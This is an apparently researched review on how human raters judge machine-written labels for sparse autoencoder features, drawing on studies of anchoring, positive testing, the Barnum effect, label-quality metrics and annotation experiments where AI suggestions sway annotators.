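Knowing the answer doesn't always make a pattern seem clearer than it is. Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff (2005), in *Object identification in preschool children and adults*, showed people a clear drawing that gradually became harder to make out, and asked when they could no longer identify it. Young children who knew what the object was overestimated how long they could still recognise it, compared with children who had to identify an unknown object as it became clearer, but adults did not. This is mild evidence against the worry that the labels inflated the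 clarity scores in the ADAPT study, though recognising a familiar object is much easier than finding a theme in near-gibberish.

### When the first guess is the rater's own

Someone who starts from the evidence also forms early ideas, and these can be wrong. In a 1964 experiment described by Bernstein and colleagues, Bruner and Potter showed adults pictures of common objects that slowly came into focus. The more blurred the picture was at the start, the worse people were at identifying it. In another experiment, people who watched pictures sharpen from extreme to moderate blur did far worse than people who watched them blur from moderate to extreme. Bruner and Potter proposed that viewers have trouble giving up wrong guesses they make about the early images.

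Bernstein and colleagues found the same effect with 16 adults and 48 children aged three to five. They used 48 line drawings and four ways of obscuring them, such as blurring and cropping. In every age group and with every method, people needed a clearer image to name an object if it started out very obscure than if it started out moderately obscure. Wrong guesses may not be the whole reason, because people had less time to look at each image in the very obscure series. Each of those images stayed on screen for 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds in the other series, to keep the total viewing time equal.

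The experiment suggests a possible problem with the evidence-first condition in feature rating. A rater might write down "letters and post" for the feature that responds to misspellings, then resist the correct label when it appears, because writing the idea down could make it harder to drop. If this happened often, label-first ratings would be higher because the evidence-first raters were too harsh, but the difference would look the same as inflation caused by the label.

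### Judging somebody else's answer

Rating a label requires a person to entertain it, and entertaining an idea can make it more convincing. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) recount that before the 1976 US presidential election, people who imagined Gerald Ford winning judged a Ford victory more likely than people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning did. Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviewed experiments of this kind and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true.

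Koehler proposes that people become more confident in a hypothesis because they temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it could account for the evidence. While doing this, they frame the problem around the hypothesis, use it to interpret the evidence and search for information that bears on it, giving less attention to the alternatives. Any task that involves treating a hypothesis as true should therefore raise confidence in it. Checking a label against activating examples is such a task, particularly for raters who look mainly for matches (the positive test strategy).

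The claim may be too broad. *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning* (Brockbank and Walker, 2022) found that explaining affected which hypotheses people came up with but not how they judged them. If this holds for feature labels, asking raters to explain a pattern might change the labels they write but not their ratings of labels they are given.

A later experiment is closer to the difference between finding a pattern and judging one supplied by someone else. Koehler and Harvey (1997), in *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, gave people the outlines of 60 countries with a few facts about each, such as population and literacy rate. Fourteen people guessed the name of each country and gave the probability that they were right. Another 14 saw the same clues with those guesses filled in and judged the same probability. The guesses were right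 32% of the time. The people who made them gave an average probability of 38%, and the people who only judged them gave 50%. The judges were also worse at telling right guesses from wrong ones, so subtracting 12 points from their answers would not have corrected them. A third group wrote down an alternative after reading each guess, but their average was still 52%.

Koehler and Harvey suggest that people who produce an answer themselves have already considered several others, which stay in mind and lower their confidence. People who are given an answer compare it only with a vague "something else". This applies well to labels, because a rater who first sees the label "missing" may never think of "legal citations" as an alternative.

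The effect depends on the task. It shrank when people guessed the dates of historical events, and it had reversed in earlier work by Koehler where everyone chose from a fixed list of answers. Labels are open-ended, like the countries, so on this evidence label-first ratings should be too high on average. But the people who guessed were judging their own answers, while an evidence-first rater judges a label somebody else wrote. The rater may disagree with that label, which would lower the rating for a different reason.

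### A label is better evidence than a wheel

Feature rating is most like the tasks that combined unclear material with a plausible suggestion, such as those using the photographs and the reversed recordings. Activating examples are often at least as unclear, and language models write labels that sound reasonable even when they are wrong. Two differences could make the effect on features smaller. Medical students know which signs to expect with each disease, so a suggested diagnosis gives them a list of things to look for, which a label like "missing" doesn't give a rater. A set of 20 extracts also gives a rater more chances than a single photograph to notice that the suggestion is wrong.

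The analogy with the wheel is weaker still. The wheel gave people no information about Africa, so any influence it had was an error. But a label usually comes from a model that has read dozens of activating examples, and a sensible rater should give it some weight. Schley and Weingarten found that random numbers have smaller effects, which suggests that people partly treat anchors as information.

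Suppose that 70% of a model's labels are right, and that a rater finds extracts that are twice as likely if the label is right as if it is wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence = 7/3 × 2 = 14/3

A rater with good reason to trust the label would put the probability that it is right at about 82%. A rater who started from even odds would reach 2 to 1, or 67%. The 15-point difference comes from the first rater's reason for trusting the label, so it would be wrong to call it a bias if the aim were to guess whether the label is right.

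In a spot check, researchers want to know how well the extracts support the label, independently of the labelling model's reputation. Suppose a rater has already taken that reputation into account and reports 82%. If the researchers then combine this rating with their own 70% estimate of the model's reliability, they will get 92%, because they have counted the same information twice. The 82% figure is right for a visitor to Neuronpedia who wants the best guess about one feature, but a study testing how good the labels are needs the 67% figure based on the extracts alone, which is harder to obtain if the rater reads the label first.

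## Why can a vague or wrong label seem to fit?

Even a rater who ignores the labelling model's reputation and reads every extract carefully can approve a label that is far too broad, because activating examples don't show where the feature is inactive. Psychologists found a similar problem in experiments where people tried to discover a rule and became confident in the wrong one.

### A rule wider than the guess

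Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To find it, the students wrote other sets of three numbers, giving a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

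Six students gave the correct rule, that the numbers were in increasing order, at their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, most often that the numbers went up in twos, and one never announced a rule. A student who thought the numbers went up in twos might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" both times and feel surer. But every set that goes up in twos is also in increasing order, so no such set could get a "no". To discover the mistake, the student would have had to try a set like 1, 2, 10, expecting a "no".

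Students whose first announcement was wrong had tried an average of 3.7 sets, compared with 8 for those whose first announcement was right. Of the 22 students who were wrong, 15 had tried no sets that conflicted with the reasons they had given. For 18 of the 22, the reason behind their first set became at least part of the rule they announced.

Wason thought these students were seeking confirmation. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) attributed the behaviour to a more general habit, the *positive test strategy*, in which people test a hypothesis by checking cases where they expect it to hold. They argued that this is often sensible. The strategy failed here because the guess was narrower than the rule. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the guess "going up in twos" would have been too broad, and a positive test such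 as 1, 3, 5 would have got a "no" straight away. The students would then have learned nothing from testing sets that don't go up in twos, because none of those are consecutive even numbers.

### Which texts could count against a label?

Wason's students chose their own tests, but feature raters usually judge the examples researchers show them. When those examples are texts that activate the feature, the rater checks whether the label applies to them. Klayman and Ha call this a positive target test, which starts from cases known to have the property being explained (here, activating the feature). Wason's students mostly ran positive hypothesis tests, which start from cases the hypothesis covers and check whether they have the property. Both belong to the positive test strategy, but they expose opposite mistakes. Checking activating texts can show that a label is too narrow, because some of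 the texts won't match it, but it cannot show that a label is too broad.

In an invented example, a feature is active on 20 of 1,000 excerpts. One proposed label, "legal text", applies to 200 excerpts, including 18 of the 20 activating ones. The other, "legal citations", applies to 20 excerpts, 15 of them activating. The table gives the chance that an excerpt picked at random from each group will count against the label.

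| Text to check | What would count against the label | "Legal text" | "Legal citations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that activates the feature | The label doesn't apply | 2 in 20 (10%) | 5 in 20 (25%) |
| One the label applies to | The feature is inactive | 182 in 200 (91%) | 5 in 20 (25%) |
| One that doesn't activate the feature | The label applies | 182 in 980 (19%) | 5 in 980 (0.5%) |
| One the label doesn't apply to | The feature is active | 2 in 800 (0.25%) | 5 in 980 (0.5%) |

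The first two rows are the positive tests. For "legal citations", they are about 50 times more likely to reveal a mistake than the other two. The label misses five activating texts and wrongly covers five others, and it is much easier to find five texts among 20 than among 980. This is the core of Klayman and Ha's defence of positive testing, which works well when the property is rare and the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases. Sparse autoencoder features are designed to activate rarely, so the first condition usually holds.

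"Legal text" breaks the second condition because it covers ten times as many excerpts as the feature does. A rater who checks the 20 activating texts finds two mismatches for "legal text" and five for "legal citations", so they will reasonably prefer the worse label. The quickest way to expose the error would be to check whether the feature is active on any legal text, since nine times out of ten it isn't. The problem is therefore that the usual rating task includes only the half of positive testing that checks activating texts, rather than positive testing itself.

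Raters might well look for counterexamples if they had the chance. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) reports that students consistently tried to disconfirm a hypothesis when they only had to assess it, not discover it. Assessing a given hypothesis is closer to the rater's job than Wason's task is, but raters who see only a page of activating examples can't search for counterexamples, even if they want to.

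The way SAEs learn can also make the natural label too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes feature absorption, a problem Chanin and colleagues identified. Because training favours few active features at once, a general "math" feature may stay inactive on algebra texts if a more specific "algebra" feature is active there. The general feature's activating examples would all be mathematical, so "mathematics" would seem to fit them perfectly. To see the problem, a rater would have to notice that algebra was missing from the examples, which is much harder than noticing something that is there.

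### Recall, precision and overlap

Three standard measures separate these mistakes:

recall = activating inputs the label applies to / all activating inputs

precision = activating inputs the label applies to / all inputs the label applies to

intersection over union (IoU) = activating inputs the label applies to / inputs that activate the feature, fit the label, or both

"Legal text" has a recall of 18/20 = 0.90, a precision of 18/200 = 0.09 and an IoU of 18/202, or about 0.09. "Legal citations" has a recall and precision of 0.75 each and an IoU of 15/25 = 0.60. A rater who sees only activating examples can estimate only the recall.

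The label "legal text" helps narrow the search for excerpts that activate the feature. The feature is active on 9% of legal excerpts and 0.25% of the rest, so a legal excerpt is 36 times as likely to activate it. But anyone who used the label to predict that the feature would be active on a given legal excerpt would be wrong 91% of the time.

Oikarinen and colleagues give a smaller example with a neuron that is active only on pets. Their test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

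| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On recall, "animal" ties with the correct label. On precision, "dog" and "cat" do. Only IoU puts "pet" alone at the top.

The example comes from NeuronEval, a framework that treats nearly every test of a label as a comparison between two lists. One list records how active the neuron or feature is on each input, and the other records whether the label applies to that input. Oikarinen and colleagues used it to compare 18 ways of scoring how well the lists match, drawn from 19 earlier studies and from standard statistics.

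Each measure went through two checks. The missing labels test randomly deleted about half of the inputs that a correct label applies to, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra labels test added random inputs until the list was about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too general. A useful measure should give the altered list a lower score. Both checks were run on real neurons in eight vision and language settings and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score showed a noticeable drop more than 90% of the time in every case.

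Recall fell for 98.7% of real neurons when inputs were missing and for none when there were extra ones. Precision had the opposite weakness, falling for 99.8% when there were extra inputs but only 45.7% when inputs were missing. Five measures passed both tests: IoU, F1-score (which combines precision and recall), correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy failed both because most inputs neither activate the feature nor fit the label, and these count as correct and outweigh the errors. In the legal example, the label "legal text" classifies 816 of the 1,000 excerpts correctly, an accuracy of 82%, while a label that applied to nothing would score 98%.

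Adding inputs at random is an artificial way to make a label too general, but Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results with real broader categories. They call the tests necessary but not sufficient, so a measure that passes may still have other faults.

Researchers keep measuring recall with human raters largely because it takes far fewer judgements. The legal feature would need 20 for recall and 1,000 for the full comparison, most of them on texts obviously unrelated to the label. A five-point rating of a whole set is less precise than recall, though Oikarinen and colleagues see it as a rougher way of asking the same question, whether the label applies to each input. A rater may also take points off "legal text" simply because it sounds vague. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes this in its instructions. The judge sees a label with activating examples and has to be "conservative"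 about words such as "things" and "terms". That should catch the vaguest labels. But if all the examples are court judgments, a judge still can't tell whether the feature is active on court judgments in general or only on some of them.

### Do a few inactive examples solve it?

Adding random non-activating inputs helps raters catch very broad labels, but it works much less well for labels that are only somewhat too broad. Among 20 random excerpts that don't activate the legal feature, about four would be legal text, and an attentive rater would notice them. But the chance that a sample of 20 includes even one of the five citations that "legal citations" wrongly covers is about 10%.

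Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in a common shortcut, computing correlation on a sample that is half highly activating inputs and half random ones. Correlation passed both tests on ordinary samples, but on these samples the score dropped for only 60.3% of neurons in the extra labels test. OpenAI's GPT-2 study and Templeton and colleagues both scored their labels on such samples.

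Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how a wrong label can seem to fit, using the example of a neuron that is active on "2000" but not "2001" and is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's method scored a label on five texts with top activations and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will contain it, so the label would nearly always get a perfect score.

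They then checked 300 of OpenAI's labels, all from the small group with scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had a language model write sentences containing words that each label should cover, and checked whether the neuron was active on those words. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for anything that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

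These are old labels of single neurons in an old model, so the figures don't show how good SAE labels are now. The low recall still matters because a high score on top activating examples was meant to guarantee at least good recall. Recall was probably low because Huang and colleagues counted every input that activated the neuron, including weak activations, which a page of top examples leaves out. A rater who sees only the top examples is therefore measuring recall for the strongest activations, and the label may do much worse on the rest.

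The examples may also share something unrelated to the feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives three high-activation examples for feature 1430. All three come from step-by-step reasoning, such as a passage about subtracting 5 from both sides of an equation, so most people would probably label it a reasoning feature. But it is just as active on a sentence about a sculpture made of a large cube and a wide rectangle. The study concludes that the feature responds to a cluster of technical and geometric words that often appear in reasoning. Non-activating examples would not have been enough to reveal this, because the sentence that shows the label is wrong activates the feature. Somebody had to think of a text that used the vocabulary without the reasoning.

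Some recent tests choose their inactive examples more carefully. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 activating examples from across the range of activation, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 "harder negatives", which are inactive examples on which a similar feature is active. For the legal feature, these might be contracts and judgments without citations, which would show that the label "legal text" is too broad. In that study, though, language models judge the examples instead of people.

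### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People can also be impressed by a description that is accurate but would suit many others equally well. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a personality questionnaire and, a week later, handed each a personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, with 13 statements taken mostly from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

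The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 4.26, and 34 of the 39 students gave it a 4 or a 5. When they judged the 13 statements individually, they accepted 10.2 on average, and 38 students accepted the one about self-criticism. The students also rated the questionnaire based on the sketch, and only one gave it less than a 4. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

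Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, after the circus owner who aimed to have a little something for everybody. The effect is easy to reproduce. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 students took a fake test online, and 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point.

Forer's explanation is close to the distinction between recall and precision. He called such statements "universally valid", meaning that they are true of a person but equally true of most other people, so a person's agreement with them can't show that the test works. Similarly, a label like "descriptive language" could get high ratings for hundreds of features. Forer also concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than judgements of specific statements, which is a reason to be wary of a single score for how well a label fits 20 texts.

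The comparison is limited because raters have no personal stake in a feature, whereas Dickson and Kelly's (1985) review, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, found that people accept flattering sketches of themselves more readily than unflattering ones. Most studies also found higher acceptance when experimenters described the sketch as written specifically "for you". A label on a feature's own page also suggests that it was written for that feature, though probably much less strongly.

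Dickson and Kelly also object to calling the participants gullible. People accept many of these statements because the statements do fit and because people have nothing else to compare them with. In a study they review, Greene (1977) asked people directly whether a sketch described them as unique individuals. They said that it was accurate but could apply just as well to their classmates. Raters who give "descriptive language" a high score might also recognize that it is vague if the form had a separate question about whether the label would suit other features equally well.

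### What a change of order can and can't repair

Forer's students had known the evidence about themselves all their lives before they read the sketch. They hadn't written down an interpretation of it, so this wasn't a full evidence-first condition, but it suggests that familiarity with the evidence gives little protection against a vague description. Similarly, a rater of the legal feature might read all 20 activating texts, write "court cases and contracts", then see the label "legal text" and agree with it. The order effect would be zero, but the label's precision would still be 0.09. A study could therefore find no order effect in a set of labels that are mostly far too broad.

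Seeing the label first may also add to the problem. Someone who has already written "references to other cases" can compare that narrower description with "legal text" and may notice how loose the label is. Someone who read the label first, like the judges in Koehler and Harvey's experiment with countries, may never think of an alternative. If so, the order effect should be larger for vague labels than for precise ones. None of the experiments described here tested this, because neither Wason nor Forer varied when people saw the hypothesis.

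Showing non-activating texts supplies the missing evidence, but whether it also removes the influence of an early label depends on whether the rater knows which texts activate the feature. Suppose a rater reads 20 activating and 20 non-activating texts and decides for each whether the label applies. A rater who starts from the evidence says yes to 12 of the activating texts and 4 of the others, a gap of eight. Now suppose reading the label first makes raters more willing to say yes to doubtful texts. If they don't know which texts activate the feature, they should say yes more often in both groups, perhaps to 15 and 7 texts. The gap is still eight, so a score based on it wouldn't change.

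But if the page marks the texts as activating or non-activating, the rater has a reason to find the label's theme in the activating texts but not in the others. The rater might then find it in 15 activating texts and 4 non-activating ones, a gap of 11. The label would look better than it did to the evidence-first rater, even though both raters saw the same non-activating texts.

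## How much do suggested labels move text annotators?

Text annotation is the closest task to feature rating in which researchers have randomly assigned who sees a machine's suggestion. Annotators read a passage and give it short verbal labels, often with no clear right answer. Most of these experiments compare seeing a suggestion with seeing none, so they measure the total effect of a suggestion. The effect of seeing it first is probably only part of that. Radiology researchers have directly compared showing a suggestion before and after radiologists make their own judgment.

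### Labels for conversations about vaccines

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 paid online annotators. Most of them read excerpts from group conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. Community workers had written a codebook for these conversations, a fixed list of 20 labels such as "Employers" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". The annotators ticked any that applied.

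A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels for each excerpt in one of three ways: as a list headed "Suggested tags", as the same list with a note saying it came from AI, or as highlights on the answer options. Five people annotated each of the 200 excerpts in each condition. The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who chose the label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
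|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the highlighted labels, so a more prominent display seems to have influenced annotators more. Mentioning AI made little difference, since the top-row results for all three displays were within six points of each other. This is evidence against automation bias as the main cause, though people who saw only "Suggested tags" may have guessed that a machine wrote them.

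Majority voting makes the change look larger than it was for individual annotators. If each of five annotators independently has a 45% chance of choosing a label, a majority will choose it 41% of the time. If each has a 70% chance, a majority will choose it 84% of the time. A shift of about 25 points per person could therefore produce most of the jump in the top row. Averaging feature ratings doesn't magnify shifts this way.

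Careless clicking doesn't explain the results well. Annotators who saw suggestions did no worse on questions that checked their understanding, and they reported more confidence in their answers. They also spent longer on each excerpt (66 to 79 seconds, against 54 in the control group), though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

It is unclear whether they had reason to be more confident, because the study had no expert answer key. With 20 options to consider, an annotator can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may be a useful reminder. The label "Basing decisions on data" won a majority for 4 of the 200 excerpts in the control group and for 19 among people who saw GPT-4's list. Either the control group missed many speakers who had weighed the evidence on vaccines, or those who saw the list found this motive where it was absent.

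### When the answer key starts from the answers

Researchers often use human labels to test whether a model can do the annotation itself. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the control group's majority labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were identical in both tests, so the whole improvement came from the change in the human labels. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it was scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

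Label-first rating has the same circularity. A labelling model proposes the label "missing" for a feature, a rater reads it, and the rater's score becomes the evidence that the model labels features well. If the label changed how the rater understood the texts, the model has influenced the evaluation of its own labels.

This can also distort comparisons between labelling methods. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) showed this for parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical links between words. Berzak, Huang and colleagues built three answer keys for 360 sentences written by learners of English. One reviewer corrected a person's analysis, another corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a third corrected the output of the RBG parser. The reviewers didn't know whether they were correcting a person's work or a program's. The table gives the percentage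 of words for which each parser matched each key.

| The key began as | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's analysis | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human-based answer key, but each scored about four points higher than the other on the key made by reviewing its own output. Each also scored higher on the key made from the other parser's output than on the human-based key, because the parsers produced some of the same analyses and reviewers left them unchanged.

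The parser-based keys were also worse. For each sentence, a fifth annotator compared the keys wherever they disagreed, without knowing which was which. These annotators preferred the human-based version in 57% to 64% of cases. The preference rose to between 74% and 85% when a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, but was only 52% to 58% when both parsers had given it. By analogy, a label that several models propose independently may do less harm than one that only a single model proposes, unless the models make the same mistake.

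Annotators also agree more when they see the same suggestions. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which annotators labeling parts of speech agreed on 92.8% of words when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. The rise from 8% to 38% in the vaccine study is similar, although it counts only agreement on labels GPT-4 had proposed. Both results fit the earlier model, in which a label shifts two raters in the same direction.

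In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbot conversations, annotators first worked alone, then reviewed the cases where a language model had disagreed with them, with the model's label and reasons shown. They found many of the model's labels acceptable, but the study warns against treating this as independent agreement.

### Gains when the machine is right, losses when it is wrong

Tasks with known answers can show whether suggestions make people more accurate. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 paid online workers to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Each person judged 20 responses without help, 20 with a verdict from GPT-4, and others with both a verdict and an explanation. The researchers chose the items so that the verdict was right 80% of the time.

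| | Overall accuracy, no verdict | Overall accuracy, with verdict | Errors where GPT-4 was wrong, no verdict | Errors where GPT-4 was wrong, with verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 69.6% | 70.3% | 51.6% | 66.0% |
| Online workers | 71.4% | 74.2% | 53.6% | 75.5% |

Across all the displays with a verdict, people were slightly but statistically significantly more accurate than they were without one. Judging from the online workers' figures, a correct verdict raised their accuracy by about 9 points, while a wrong one lowered it by about 22. At those rates, showing the verdicts would help only if more than about 71% of them were right. This threshold is rough because people might learn to trust a model less if it were wrong more often. Case histories helped and hurt the electrocardiogram readers in the same way.

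The tutors followed wrong verdicts less often than the online workers did, but they also overrode correct ones more often. They may have been less willing to defer rather than more expert, since they were no more accurate than the workers without a verdict.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to rating a label, because people judged an answer they had already been given. The 2,784 participants looked at tables from company reports and decided whether a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by AI, was correct. Of the errors the researchers had planted, participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of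 that low rate was due to the AI's answer and how much to the difficulty of the rules.

It did randomise other parts of the procedure. Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer of its answers than the other participants did, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but this difference in accuracy disappeared in a fuller statistical model. A feature-rating form that asks for a better label after every low score might similarly discourage low scores.

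A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect on accuracy. Participants also did about equally well on later tables whether the AI's first three answers were all right or all wrong, which is some evidence against the idea that raters form a lasting opinion of a labelling model from the first few labels they see.

Attitudes toward AI mattered more. People who were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct answers. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do and may therefore overlook more of its mistakes. Since the researchers didn't assign these attitudes, something else about the sceptics could explain the difference.

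### Are experts harder to sway?

The annotators in the parser study had trained for two months and worked on similar sentences for another five months, and the parsers' output still influenced them. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested only four experts in international policy, who analysed interviews about AI policy in India.

The four experts first listed the topics in a set of transcripts. Two worked unaided and found 14 and 21 topics, which they merged into a list of 27. The other two started from 22 topics suggested by GPT-4 and mostly combined or deleted them, producing lists of 14 and 12, which they merged into a list of 12. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, which included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. With two people per group, this is little more than an anecdote, but it fits Koehler and Harvey's experiment,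 in which people who judged supplied country names seemed to consider fewer alternatives.

The experts then assigned the final topics to the paragraphs of new transcripts. Each labelled one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. They also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, which may mean they checked less carefully.

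One expert's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 0.29 to 0.84 and another's only from 0.60 to 0.62, although differences between the transcripts could explain some of this. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value, but their test treats every paragraph as independent evidence. If suggestions had no effect, four experts would all move towards GPT-4 by chance about one time in 16.

Other studies found little or no harm. In *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists extracted details such as tumour grade from 893 cancer reports with a language model's answers already filled in, and from 196 of the same reports without them. Kappa differed between the two conditions by 0.015 on average, with a median difference of zero. The pathologists may have remembered some reports when they annotated them a second time, which would shrink any difference. They were also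 co-authors who knew that anchoring was a concern.

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found that starting from an accurate parser's output made syntactic annotation faster and more consistent without reducing its quality. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* reports a similar result for marking personal details in medical records, but warns that a worse tool might lower quality. Suggestions can also catch oversights. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only after making their own first judgement, and the model found some examples they had missed.

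The material probably explains more of the difference between these results and the larger effects than expertise does. A pathology report usually states the tumour's grade, so a reader can check a suggested grade against the text, whereas an excerpt from a conversation doesn't state whether the speaker was "basing decisions on data". Most feature labels are more like the conversation example, particularly when they name a theme instead of a word.

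### From choosing a label to rating one

Most of these studies had annotators choose labels, whereas feature raters give scores. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 online workers score chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half also saw a reference reply with a score of 100. Their ratings averaged 72.9, compared with 58.9 for the others. When the two qualities appeared on separate screens, the averages were 69.0 and 61.3.

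The reference improved consistency between raters in three of four comparisons. The largest gain was for coherence on its own screen, where a measure of agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.73. In the fourth comparison, agreement fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84.

Without a reference, the numbers had no fixed meaning, so two people who thought equally well of a reply could have given it 59 and 73. The higher scores therefore may not be inflated. The study also showed raters the reference text and the number 100 together, so it can't separate their effects. It is a better guide to how raters might respond to a label with an automated score beside it than to the effect of a label alone.

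Research on search engines shows that the documents judges see first can raise or lower their later ratings. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which judges who started with 20 high-quality documents rated later ones about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than judges who started with poor ones. In another experiment, judges who saw a "perfect" document first were more likely to call the next one perfect too. These effects came from other documents, not from a suggested answer, but feature raters also work through many items in a row. A study should therefore vary the order of the features as well as whether raters see the label or the evidence first.

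Thomas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Eickhoff that is closer to label-first rating. Judges rated documents using invented background information, then failed to adjust their ratings after seeing the real content. Most feature raters, by contrast, see the evidence before they give a score.

The jump from 40% to more than 80% in the vaccine study probably overstates how much a suggested label would affect feature ratings. GPT-4's suggestions brought a label to the annotators' attention as well as recommending it. Feature raters can't overlook the label, whichever order they work in, because they have to answer a question about it on the form.

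On the other hand, a codebook limits how broadly or narrowly annotators can interpret a label. The annotators of the vaccine conversations could look up every label's definition, but a feature label like "missing" has none. A generous rater can apply it to any kind of absence, while a literal one, like P2 in the DECODE study, can limit it to the word itself. Seeing the label first might therefore help or hurt individual feature labels more than codebook labels, even if the average effect is smaller.

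The possible increase also depends on the starting level. Unaided annotators accepted fewer than half of GPT-4's labels, so acceptance had plenty of room to rise. A feature label that scores 4.5 out of 5 from raters who see the evidence first can gain at most half a point, so a study with mostly good labels could find a small order effect even if its raters were easily swayed.

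## Does it matter whether people see the machine's answer first?

A fair test of order gives everyone the same suggestion and varies only when it appears, which most of the annotation experiments did not do. Researchers who study AI decision aids have run a few such tests. None involved neural network features, but one with veterinary radiologists closely resembles the comparison between label-first and evidence-first rating.

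### Reading X-rays before or after the AI

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool gave each finding a confidence score and flagged it with a red triangle if the score was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, then saw the output and could change their answers. The answer key was the majority verdict of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

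| Final answers | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had not flagged | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
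| Found the AI useful | 36% of X-rays | 17% of X-rays |

The two-point difference in overall agreement looks small partly because only 7% of the findings were present, and people easily agree when a finding is absent. Among the findings the AI flagged, the difference was six points. With 19 people, neither figure is precise. The p-values were 0.04 and 0.07, both from one-sided tests.

The 60% threshold provides more convincing evidence. The AI gave similar scores to findings just below and just above 60%, but it marked only the higher group with a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored 55–59% and 48% of those that scored 60–65%, a difference of 28 percentage points. For those who diagnosed first, the figures were 25% and 40%, a difference of 15 points. They had made nearly all their decisions before any triangle appeared, so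 their 15 points probably reflect real differences between the findings. That leaves about 13 points to attribute to the triangle, and a model fitted to all the scores gives the same result. The triangle added almost no information, because the score was also on the screen.

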